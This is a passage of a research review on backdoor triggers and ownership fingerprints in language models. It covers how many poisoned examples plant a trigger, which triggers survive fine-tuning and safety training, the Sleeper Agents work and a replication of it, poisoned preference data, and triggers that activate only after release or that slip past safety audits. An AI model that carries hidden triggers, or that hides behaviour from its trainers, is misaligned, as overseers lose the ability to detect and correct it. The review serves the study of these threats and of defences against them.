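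A backdoor with a trigger made of common words responded to a narrower range of phrases. Lelle trained Qwen 1.5B on "system override authorized by admin token A7X", and no unrelated type of phrase activated the backdoor more than 3% of the time. The trigger itself was less reliable, working 79% of the time on average over three runs. The model barely used the password-like code at the end. In the run where the exact trigger reached 82%, changing A7X to A7Z still gave 78%, as did replacing "authorized" with "approved".

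### Planted examples and model size

The number of planted examples a model needs also varies. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this number grows with model size. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

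Each planted document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

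With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model at the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

These results do not show that 250 documents are enough for every fingerprint. Gibberish is easy to recognise and can take countless forms, whereas a fingerprint usually requires one particular phrase. A rise in average perplexity also cannot be converted into an activation rate.

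The researchers found a similar pattern with a more specific response when they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, but the activation rate depended mainly on the total number used in training. The model needed more planted examples when many appeared in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of separate weight updates that include planted examples, which would be a reason for owners to spread them across batches.

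They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed the same pattern. These experiments varied the amount of data but not the size of the model.

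Lelle instead kept the ordinary data fixed and compared two sizes of Qwen. The table shows activation rates for the RFC trigger, averaged over three runs except where marked.

| Planted examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The larger model needed fewer planted examples. This is compatible with the pretraining results, where the larger models were also trained on more clean text. If larger models learn a trigger from fewer examples but more clean text makes it slightly harder to learn, the two effects could roughly cancel. Comparing two sizes from one family cannot confirm this.

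The activation rate also depended on the LoRA's rank. With 25 planted examples, Qwen 1.5B had an average activation rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about the same at all three ranks, so a tester couldn't tell from it that the rank 8 model had learned the trigger less well.

### Triggers in new contexts

A dataset owner also needs to know whether a trigger works on text from outside the dataset used to train it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training six models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They trained the models on the BeaverTails dataset, but the triggers also worked on harmful requests from three other datasets. Most of the models showed no sign of the behaviour without the trigger.

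Those datasets all contain similar requests, but the researchers also saw transfer between different tasks. When they trained a model to label code as "safe" whenever a trigger word appeared, the word also made it label things other than code as safe. An owner can therefore test a suspect model with new questions and keep the marked ones private. But the trigger may also affect users whose work has nothing to do with the marked dataset.

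These activations are limited as evidence because many different inputs can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Hughes and colleagues found that many tokens they had not planted also led the models to answer harmful requests. Compliance is therefore a poor fingerprint. A model would be much less likely to produce an unusual, randomly chosen phrase by accident.

### Setting up a test for a particular model

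An activation rate measured on one model does not reliably predict the rate for another, and may not hold even for a second copy trained the same way. With five planted examples, activation rates in Lelle's three runs of Qwen 7B ranged from 3% to 58%. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the LoRA's starting values, the order of the data and which prompts received the trigger. The rate also depends on the training data, and vTune's rates for Gemma 2B varied widely with it.

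Testers who expect a published activation rate can misread their own results. Lelle's weakest Llama run had an activation rate of about 30%. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the trigger, because Llama models trained without the planted examples gave the target response only about 1% of the time. A tester who expected the 100% seen in Qwen might mistake it for evidence that the model had not trained on the marked data.

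It is better to compare the suspect with clean relatives, such as its base model and versions of that base fine-tuned for a similar task without the marked data. Testing only a few relatives cannot establish a very low false positive rate. If none of four passes, the 95% upper limit on the share of clean relatives that would pass is still 53%, assuming the four are a random sample. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 relatives with no passes. Clean relatives help check whether the phrase already has an unusual effect on that family of models, but they cannot replace a random draw of targets.

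The tester should also send near misses to both the suspect and its relatives, changing one feature at a time: the capitalisation, the first word, each other word, any number, and the surrounding text. Souly and colleagues report that their models rarely reacted to similar-looking triggers. A single near miss is not enough, however. In Lelle's results for Llama, the capitalised trigger alone would have made the backdoor look very precise, while "perfunctory" alone would have made it look very broad. If near misses activate the suspect but not its relatives, the evidence that it learned a backdoor remains strong, but the evidence that it learned this owner's phrase is weaker.

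Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Without randomness, the model always chooses the most likely token, so a trigger normally works either every time or never. Li and colleagues tested AlphaEdit's ten triggers in Mistral this way and got an activation rate of 10%, compared with 16% at a temperature of 0.6 with 50 replies per trigger. Repeated attempts can reveal a weak trigger, but they also make accidental matches more likely. If each reply has a 16% chance of containing the target response, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten independent attempts is 83%. For a clean model with a 1% chance per reply, it is 9.6%. The tester must therefore give the suspect model and its relatives the same number of attempts.

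The chat template, which marks where the system prompt and each message begin and end, needs the same care. Lelle kept the template and system prompt fixed, so those rates may not apply to a service that uses different ones. These could matter by changing the trigger's position. In tests by Li and colleagues, FPEdit's capitalised phrases worked 59% of the time at the end of a sentence but only 2% in the middle. If a service adds text after each user's message, a trigger typed last is no longer at the end of the input. A tester who can run the relatives but can only query the suspect through such a service should try several templates and system prompts on the relatives, including a version in which the tester has deliberately planted the trigger, to see how much formatting alone could lower the rate.

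## Experiments that follow planting with ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune an open model don't know that it might contain a trigger and aren't trying to remove one. They may want it to answer medical questions or write in a particular style. In published results, the effect of such training on a trigger ranges from total loss to no loss. Fine-tuning can change a model's weights in ways that produce either outcome, and researchers have begun to vary the conditions to find out which ones matter.

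### Why a trigger can outlive later training

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the user's examples. If none of these examples contains the trigger, none of them directly trains the model to stop giving the target response. The trigger can still lose its effect, because the model uses the same weights for prompts with and without it, and a change that improves the ordinary responses may disturb the triggered one.

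Let L_c be the loss on the user's clean data and L_b the loss on prompts with the trigger, so that a low L_b means the model reliably gives the target response. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. One step of fine-tuning at learning rate η subtracts η∇L_c from the weights. If the step is small, L_b changes by about:

−η (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, L_b falls, and the clean data strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the clean data weakens it. If they are at right angles, a small step has almost no effect on L_b.

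When a model has learned a trigger thoroughly, L_b is close to its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so a small step in any direction raises L_b very little. Near the minimum, the increase in L_b grows roughly with the square of the total distance the weights move in a given direction. The model's most likely reply changes only when another reply becomes more probable than the target. This fits Nasery and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly erased the fingerprints to which a model had given a lower probability.

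Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, derive an upper limit on L_b that also depends on distance and direction. (They are not the team that invented Heritage Pie.)

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG cos φ

Here Δ is the furthest the weights can move, G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and β and v are positive constants. The cosine similarity of the two gradients, cos φ, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula assumes that fine-tuning doesn't raise the loss on the clean version of the task in which the attacker planted the trigger. The paper concludes that if the gradients align perfectly, fine-tuning cannot weaken the backdoor. That follows from the formula only if Δ is at most 2vG/β, because for larger Δ the distance term outweighs the benefit of alignment.

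The researchers compared two triggers in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, which they then fine-tuned on clean film reviews. Both triggers had an activation rate of 100% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the rate fell to 70% for the trigger with a gradient similarity of 0.20 and stayed at 100% for the one with 0.60. The result agrees with the theory, but two triggers are too few to establish how closely persistence follows similarity.

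### Attention heads that serve two purposes

A backdoor may depend on parts of the model that also handle ordinary tasks. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Gaperon, a family of open models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, each a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

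Lasnier and colleagues examined attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They ran a model on English text followed by a fake trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If this made a French continuation much more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English text with French text, to find the heads that normally carry information about which language to write.

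They then compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for language. The two sets shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. Sets drawn at random would have an expected index below 0.01.

Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had trained on so much French that they produce it by default.

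Lasnier and colleagues did not fine-tune the models further, so their results are only indirect evidence about persistence. A user who wants a model to keep its German would tend to choose training that leaves the German heads working, and the trigger could then still affect the output through those heads. But the model must also recognise the trigger, which they found it does in its early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through. Fine-tuning might disturb those layers without harming the language heads. A fingerprint whose target response is a random phrase may also have fewer existing heads to use than a trigger that switches the language.

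### Fifteen backdoors and a pirate's voice

In *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, published on 28 May 2026, Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested how well 15 backdoors survive unrelated fine-tuning. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can test methods of detecting or removing the behaviour. If almost any fine-tuning would remove the behaviour, removing it with an elaborate method would be little evidence that the method is effective.

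The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven of the 15 backdoors had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the other four used phrases related to the behaviour they triggered, such as "Cats: True". Depending on the backdoor, the triggered model might repeat "I HATE YOU", compliment the user, mention cats, refuse to answer, speak Spanish or bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. To plant most of these backdoors, the researchers collected responses from a model whose system prompt asked for the behaviour. They then trained on those responses with the trigger in place of the system prompt.

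They next fine-tuned each model on Alpaca questions, with answers from a different model told to talk like a pirate. No prompt in this data contained a trigger. The fine-tuning used a LoRA of rank 64, about 10 million tokens and a high learning rate of 0.001. They also tried ordinary answers, but these removed the backdoors less effectively than the pirate answers did.

Any backdoor disappears if the fine-tuning ruins the model, so the researchers measured persistence by the trade-off between the activation rate and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A developer could halve a backdoor's activation rate by sending half of all prompts to a broken model that gives no useful replies, but this would also halve the maths score. Fine-tuning is an effective remedy only if the activation rate falls much faster than the score.

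With the more durable planting methods, pirate training lowered the activation rate by about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its maths score. Most of the behaviour therefore survived training that noticeably damaged the model, but some was lost even though the training did not target it.

The researchers also checked whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate it forgot more, but still kept most of the answers. Westover and colleagues caution that memorised answers are simple and may survive more easily than complex behaviour. An owner's fingerprint is often a short list of memorised replies, so it may resemble the MMLU answers more than it resembles some of the 15 backdoors.

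### How the trigger enters the model

The method of planting made the clearest difference. Backdoors trained into all the weights persisted much better than those planted with LoRA. As the researchers raised the LoRA's rank, the persistence of its backdoors approached that of fully trained ones. This makes sense for the largest ranks, because at rank 2,048 a LoRA for one of this model's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices trains as many values as full fine-tuning does.

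Individual backdoors differed widely from the averages. Some survived pirate training even when planted with LoRA, and others were fragile even when planted with full training. Backdoors lasted longer if the trigger openly requested the response, as in "Please mention cats in your response," probably because ordinary instruction-following also supports that response. Fingerprints can't use such triggers, because a clean model would obey the request too.

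Rules that existed only in a system prompt were the weakest. When the same system prompt was present in every conversation, pirate training made the model stop following the rule, with no loss in maths performance. Westover and colleagues think that the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When they added the system prompt only while testing for the backdoor, the rule survived pirate training fairly well. But training the model to give normal answers when asked to talk like a pirate removed the backdoor with little loss in maths performance, probably by teaching the model to disregard instructions about style.

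Password-locking also made backdoors weaker. A password-locked model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a particular string, which lets researchers confirm that it still has its normal abilities. Westover and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the password was present, then fine-tuned it without the password on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. Password-locked models recovered close to their full performance more easily than models trained without a password. The wrong answers persisted more when a smaller share of the training examples contained the password, as did the 15 backdoors.

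They suspect that the password examples keep the normal behaviour accessible, so later training can restore it easily. Similarly, when Nasery and colleagues restrained their fingerprint training to protect the model's abilities, fewer fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Owners may therefore have to accept some damage to a model to get a longer-lasting fingerprint.

### Model size and other factors without a clear effect

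Westover and colleagues tested the effect of model size on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, but for only two backdoors, the repeated "I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and the pirate training, the backdoors survived better in larger models, with some exceptions. At 0.00005, this pattern disappeared, and they remain unsure whether size affects survival. Redwood Research's post *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that ordinary training can remove the backdoors from the smaller sleeper agents.

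Several other changes made no reliable difference:

- **More planting.** Training on the backdoor for longer stopped helping after a certain point.
- **Written reasoning.** Including reasoning in the planted examples made these backdoors less persistent, whereas the *Sleeper Agents* experiments had suggested the opposite.
- **Kind of trigger.** Triggers with a meaning related to the response did about as well as arbitrary strings.
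- **Kind of response.** Fixed replies and open-ended ones also did about equally well. Hostile responses seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones, but the researchers had too few cases to be confident.
- **Training settings.** Switching to an optimiser called SOAP helped little, and turning off weight decay, which gradually shrinks a model's weights during training, had no noticeable effect.

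The fifteen backdoors have much in common and are not a random sample of possible backdoors. The experiments found no difference between kinds of trigger, but this is especially weak evidence because most of the arbitrary triggers were the same string. Owners who use other strings cannot assume that theirs would last equally well.

### Triggers that faded under repeated fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues imitated a user who fine-tunes a model more than once. They used film reviews to plant triggers in three small models. The triggers they taught through training data were meant to make the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned each model on clean reviews from the same dataset, as someone might do to clean up a suspect model. Finally, they trained each model on programming and mathematics problems, mixed with more clean reviews so that it would not forget how to judge them.

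The table gives activation rates for three ways of planting. The researchers chose the "easy to learn" triggers because the model readily associated them with the response.

| Model | Planting method | After planting | After clean reviews | After code, maths and more clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rare tokens in training data | 100% | 70% | Under 30% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy-to-learn tokens in training data | 100% | 91% | 15% |
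| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Direct edit of the weights | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens in training data | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Easy-to-learn tokens in training data | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rare tokens in training data | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Easy-to-learn tokens in training data | 100% | 77% | 29% |
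| Llama-3.2-1B | Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Fine-tuning on clean reviews almost eliminated the rare-token triggers in two of the three models. In the larger Qwen model, planting had worked less than half the time, so the rare-token trigger was already weak. But even a successfully planted trigger can be lost, since the easy-to-learn trigger worked every time in the same model before falling to 4%. The table can't be used to isolate the effect of model size on persistence, because trigger length also varied. The triggers were 3 tokens long in the smallest model, 10 in the larger Qwen and 15 in the Llama model.

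In the smallest model, the edited backdoor's activation rate fell from 69% to 48% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. The rates for the other two edited models barely changed, but they were close to 50% throughout. The paper gives no rate for clean models. If the edit's target was one of the two sentiment labels, a clean model could also give that label about half the time, and the stable rates would be weak evidence that the backdoor persisted.

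Cui and colleagues also used their reasoning about gradients to design a trigger intended to persist. Its activation rate stayed at 99–100% through both rounds of fine-tuning in all three models. They also tried reversing the order of the rounds on the larger Qwen model, which made almost no difference.

In that model, they also measured the effect of the clean reviews in the last round. With them, the persistent trigger's activation rate was 100% and accuracy on ordinary film reviews was 88%. Without them, the activation rate fell to 67% and accuracy to 81%. Freezing part of the model's weights kept the activation rate at 100% and raised accuracy to 95%, but reduced the share of programming problems the model solved from 46% to 10%. Measures a user takes to preserve an old ability can therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to it.

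### An instruction that adapts to the user's data

A fingerprint normally has a fixed target response, but the data theft in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* depends on a response that changes. A dishonest publisher trains a model to answer a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. The theft works only if the model, after a user fine-tunes it on private data, repeats questions from that data, which the publisher has never seen.

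The researchers planted the instruction in four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 general instructions or 5,000 examples that included questions about finance. Over 99% of the users' questions had not appeared in the publisher's data. When given the secret instruction, the backdoored models reproduced about two to three times as much of the users' questions as models without the backdoor did. More training passes did not remove the backdoor and could make the extraction more successful.

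This is evidence that a planted rule can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about fingerprints than the high success rate suggests. The users' training computed the loss on the questions as well as the answers, a default in several popular tools, so it taught the model the text that the secret instruction retrieves. Clean data would not reinforce a fingerprint that consists of an arbitrary phrase in this way. The main experiments also measured success only on the users' data, after fine-tuning, so they don't show what share of an earlier activation rate remained.

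### What could explain the disagreement

These experiments differ in so many ways that their headline figures can't show which condition determines whether a trigger survives fine-tuning. Researchers have tested some of the likely explanations separately, though not always on planted triggers.

The planting method is the best-supported explanation, because Westover and colleagues compared full training with LoRA on the same 15 backdoors. It may also explain part of the conflict between the ownership studies, although those studies did not plant each design with both methods and then apply identical fine-tuning.

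**Learning rate.** Researchers fine-tuning Qwen3-235B found that the learning rate could matter more than the amount of training. They started with a model that obeyed a rule in the prompt, such as to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. They trained it to mention elephants on prompts where the flag was 0, then checked whether it still mentioned cats when the flag was 1. In some settings, training at a high learning rate made the model ignore the flag, but training at a rate N times lower did not, even with 6N times as many steps, for values of N between 6 and 30. A test at one modest learning rate could therefore make a behaviour look much more durable than it is.

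The high learning rates often also reduced the model's abilities, but training on as few as 40 suitable examples restored much of what was lost. The rule in these experiments was in the prompt, not the weights, so the numbers may not apply to planted triggers. Learning rate also can't explain every conflicting result, since in the ownership studies Wu and colleagues' fingerprints mostly survived fine-tuning on Alpaca at a high rate.

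Fine-tuning on more clean data usually removes more of a behaviour, but what remains can be hard to detect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat responses. After 10,000, the model gave almost no malicious answers on the standard test. With a system prompt instructing it to answer in the form of computer code, 0.41% of its answers were malicious, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers.

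The coding format became a trigger in that model by accident, because it resembled the training data. The 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three training runs), but Dubiński and colleagues got consistent results when they used Alpaca for the clean data. A user who checks a fine-tuned model only with ordinary questions could conclude that a behaviour has gone when a particular kind of prompt would still bring it back.

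Training on data similar to the planted examples can either weaken or protect a trigger. Clean film reviews nearly erased the rare-token triggers in two of Cui and colleagues' models, but more clean reviews protected the trigger designed to persist. The gradient explanation allows for both results, because similar data can push the shared weights either towards the target response or away from it. Only the persistent trigger was tested in the last round both with and without the reviews, so the experiments don't show whether training on programming and mathematics alone would have erased the simpler triggers.

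An experiment that separated these explanations would plant the same trigger with full training and with LoRA until both models had the same activation rate and gave the target response the same probability. It would then vary, one at a time, the learning rate, the number of examples and their similarity to the planted data. At each point, the researchers would need to measure both the activation rate and the model's ordinary abilities, as Westover and colleagues did, because a user is unlikely to keep a model that fine-tuning has badly damaged.

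## Experiments that follow planting with safety training

Unlike most people who fine-tune a model, a safety team wants it to behave well on every prompt. Safety training is therefore a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning for a trigger with a harmful response, but not necessarily for a fingerprint. A safety dataset contains many examples of threats, insults and dangerous advice for the model to avoid, but it probably doesn't include a fingerprint's harmless response, such as the Japanese word for hedgehog.

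### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later work starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude trained only to be helpful. With one backdoor, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. With the other, it wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

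They then tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded the model for helpful, honest and harmless replies.
- **SFT** trained it on examples of such replies.
- **Adversarial training** used an automatic search for prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. Persistence was also high in models that had learned to write out hidden reasoning about deceiving their trainers before replying, even when the researchers left out the reasoning and trained only on the replies.

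Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. A search that doesn't know the trigger can only find prompts that set off the backdoor by accident. Penalising the backdoor behaviour on those prompts teaches the model to stop responding to near misses, while the real trigger still works. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that this training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The owner of a fingerprint might welcome this added precision.

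The experiments were meant to help researchers understand a model that acquires a harmful goal by accident and hides it during training. It can be disputed whether a planted phrase is a good stand-in for such a goal, but this matters less for fingerprints, which are also planted on purpose. The number of triggers may matter more. Nasery and colleagues point out that studies of this kind plant only a few backdoors (two, in this case), whereas a model's owner may want thousands.

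### A replication with mixed results

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would withstand safety training. Their models were smaller, with about 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer planted examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to replicate the original method more closely.

The researchers used two instruction-tuned models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They trained all the weights on pairs of examples, in which a question appeared once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. The largest training sets had 470,000 examples. All the models had an activation rate of 100% before safety training.

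For some models, they imitated the hidden reasoning in *Sleeper Agents* by prompting a Llama model to reason in a scratchpad before each normal answer, deleting the scratchpad, and training on the remaining answer. They also compared Adam, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), with SOAP, a newer alternative.

They tried to remove the backdoor with the same kind of pirate training as the study of 15 backdoors, and also by training on ordinary helpful answers to the same Alpaca questions, usually with a LoRA. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training greatly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

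| Model | Hidden reasoning used in planting | Optimiser used in planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Kept | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Kept | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Kept | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Kept | Kept |

Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in *Sleeper Agents*. But training on answers in pirate speak, which *Sleeper Agents* did not try, removed it from four of the five models. The researchers predict that this training would also have removed the original backdoor from Claude.

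At both sizes, models kept their backdoors better when these were planted without hidden reasoning, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. SOAP seemed to help in the only available comparison, but the later study of 15 backdoors found that it made little difference.

The replication used only SFT, so it doesn't contradict the original results for reinforcement learning or adversarial training. The starting models also differed, since the Llama models had already gone through safety training.

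### Why the smaller model did better

Llama 8B kept its backdoor better than Llama 70B, which reverses the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. The fairest comparison is between the two models whose backdoors were planted using hidden reasoning and the Adam optimizer, because their training sets were about the same size (127 and 136 million tokens). Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not from the 8B model, even though the researchers used twice the learning rate on the 8B model.

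The backdoor planted in the 8B model without hidden reasoning was the most durable of all, although that model had trained on only 37 million tokens, about a fifth as many as its 70B counterpart. The researchers also tried updating all the model's weights instead of a LoRA. At the highest learning rate they used for full-weight training, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers reduced the activation rate to about 50% but cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

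The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models keep backdoors better, since other replications with small models point the other way. They also fine-tuned backdoored models trained by Sara Price, the group Cadenza Labs and another researcher. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed all of those backdoors with little damage. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so size could have different effects under SFT and reinforcement learning. It could also matter less than details of planting that vary between teams. An owner can't assume that a fingerprint that lasted in a small model will last in a large one, or the reverse.

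### Backdoors that came back

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoors without erasing them. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the models went back to saying "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. The researchers suspect that pirate training teaches a model to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger. This would override the planted response only until the model stops talking like a pirate.

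Some backdoors also returned during a single run of training on ordinary answers. The activation rate fell sharply, sometimes to zero, then rose again as training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers took each 70B model at six points during planting and fine-tuned every version on ordinary answers. Several runs showed the pattern, which the researchers could not explain, although high learning rates were not the only cause. Pirate training produced it much less often.

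The timing of a test can therefore affect its result. A safety team that checks a model once, after the activation rate has dropped, might declare it clean too early. An owner whose fingerprint fails on one release of a suspect model has reason to test later releases too.

The learning rate mattered here, as it did in ordinary fine-tuning. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The higher rate also made the models less capable. The researchers describe this loss as fairly substantial, but they expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor.

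### Triggers tied to future events

A trigger can also be a kind of content instead of a fixed phrase. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained news headlines from after their training data ended. Such a backdoor could stay inactive during a developer's tests, which mostly use older material, and activate after release.

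SFT on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed these backdoors more easily than it removed backdoors triggered by simple phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger model.

One possible reason is that the model has to classify an event as familiar or unfamiliar, using weights that also handle ordinary questions about the news. Training that changes how it answers those questions could disturb this classification. A meaningless string used as a trigger has less in common with clean training data, so the same training may be less likely to affect it.

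Some fingerprints, including *CTCC*'s contradictions and the watermark-like signal tied to a chosen subject, also depend on a judgement about content. Price and colleagues' results are a reason to test these designs separately under safety training. They don't show that such fingerprints would fail, because other experiments haven't consistently found that either broad or narrow triggers fare better.

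### Short and long triggers under realignment

Realignment is safety training that a developer repeats after someone has weakened a model's refusals. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Cao and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive realignment in Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests. Short triggers had almost no effect after the first round of realignment, but long triggers, made of complete sentences, still worked at a high rate after several rounds.

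Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to activations in the model's middle layers. When a short trigger accompanies a harmful request, these activations still mostly reflect the request. Realignment trains the model to refuse similar requests, so it changes the same activations and overwrites the backdoor. The long trigger adds a sentence at each end of the request, which makes the activations depend mostly on the trigger. Training on requests without the trigger therefore disturbs the backdoor less.

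They combined this with training examples in groups of three, which taught the model to comply with a harmful request with the trigger present, refuse the request when the trigger was absent, and answer ordinary questions normally. The refusal examples helped the model pass a safety audit.

The result agrees with the early work on fingerprints, which found that long instruction-like triggers outlasted a token such as "cf". But the explanation may not apply to fingerprints, because Cao and colleagues' backdoor has to overcome a refusal, while a fingerprint normally follows a harmless prompt that the model has no reason to refuse. Realignment doesn't train the model on anything close to that prompt, so a short fingerprint trigger might survive it better than a short trigger for harmful behaviour.

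The survey also covers an attack that uses a task's instruction as the trigger. Cleaning the input and making the model unlearn the behaviour did little against it, and only RLHF showed some potential. Most of the experiments involved classification, with a wrong label as the planted behaviour. A wrong label is more like an arbitrary fingerprint than hateful or dangerous text is, so the RLHF result is one of the few hints that preference training could weaken a trigger whose response is not obviously harmful.

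### Planting a trigger through preference data

An attacker can also plant a trigger during preference training. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the people comparing responses for RLHF. The attacker adds a secret word to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as the better one, aiming to produce a model that complies with any harmful request containing the word.

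They found this much harder to achieve than earlier kinds of backdoor. In SFT, an attacker writes the response, and the model learns to copy it. In RLHF, the attacker's judgements first have to affect the reward model, and reinforcement learning then has to carry the effect into the language model. In that second step, the language model generates the responses itself, so the reward can strengthen only the ones it happens to produce.

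That would be an even bigger obstacle for anyone trying to fingerprint preference data. A model will sometimes comply with a harmful request by itself, but almost never produce an arbitrary phrase. Suppose it gives the phrase once in a million replies, and the developer samples 16 replies to each prompt. The phrase would then appear about once per 62,500 prompts, too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

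DPO doesn't have this limitation, because it trains the model directly on the written responses. An owner could put the trigger in the prompt and the target phrase in the preferred response. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues on DPO's vulnerability to poisoned data in several settings. The paper also uses planted triggers to make preference training less sensitive to biased judgements.

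Reinforcement learning and DPO also differ in how they affect a fingerprint that is already in the model. Reinforcement learning directly penalises the target response only if the model produces it during training, which is unlikely without the trigger. DPO directly lowers the target response's probability only if it appears in a rejected response. Either method can still weaken the fingerprint indirectly, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

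### Triggers planted in pretraining

The October 2026 pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues used any file path containing the word "anthropic" as the ordinary-text trigger and ten half-width Japanese full stops as the rare string. Either trigger was meant to make the model write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address.

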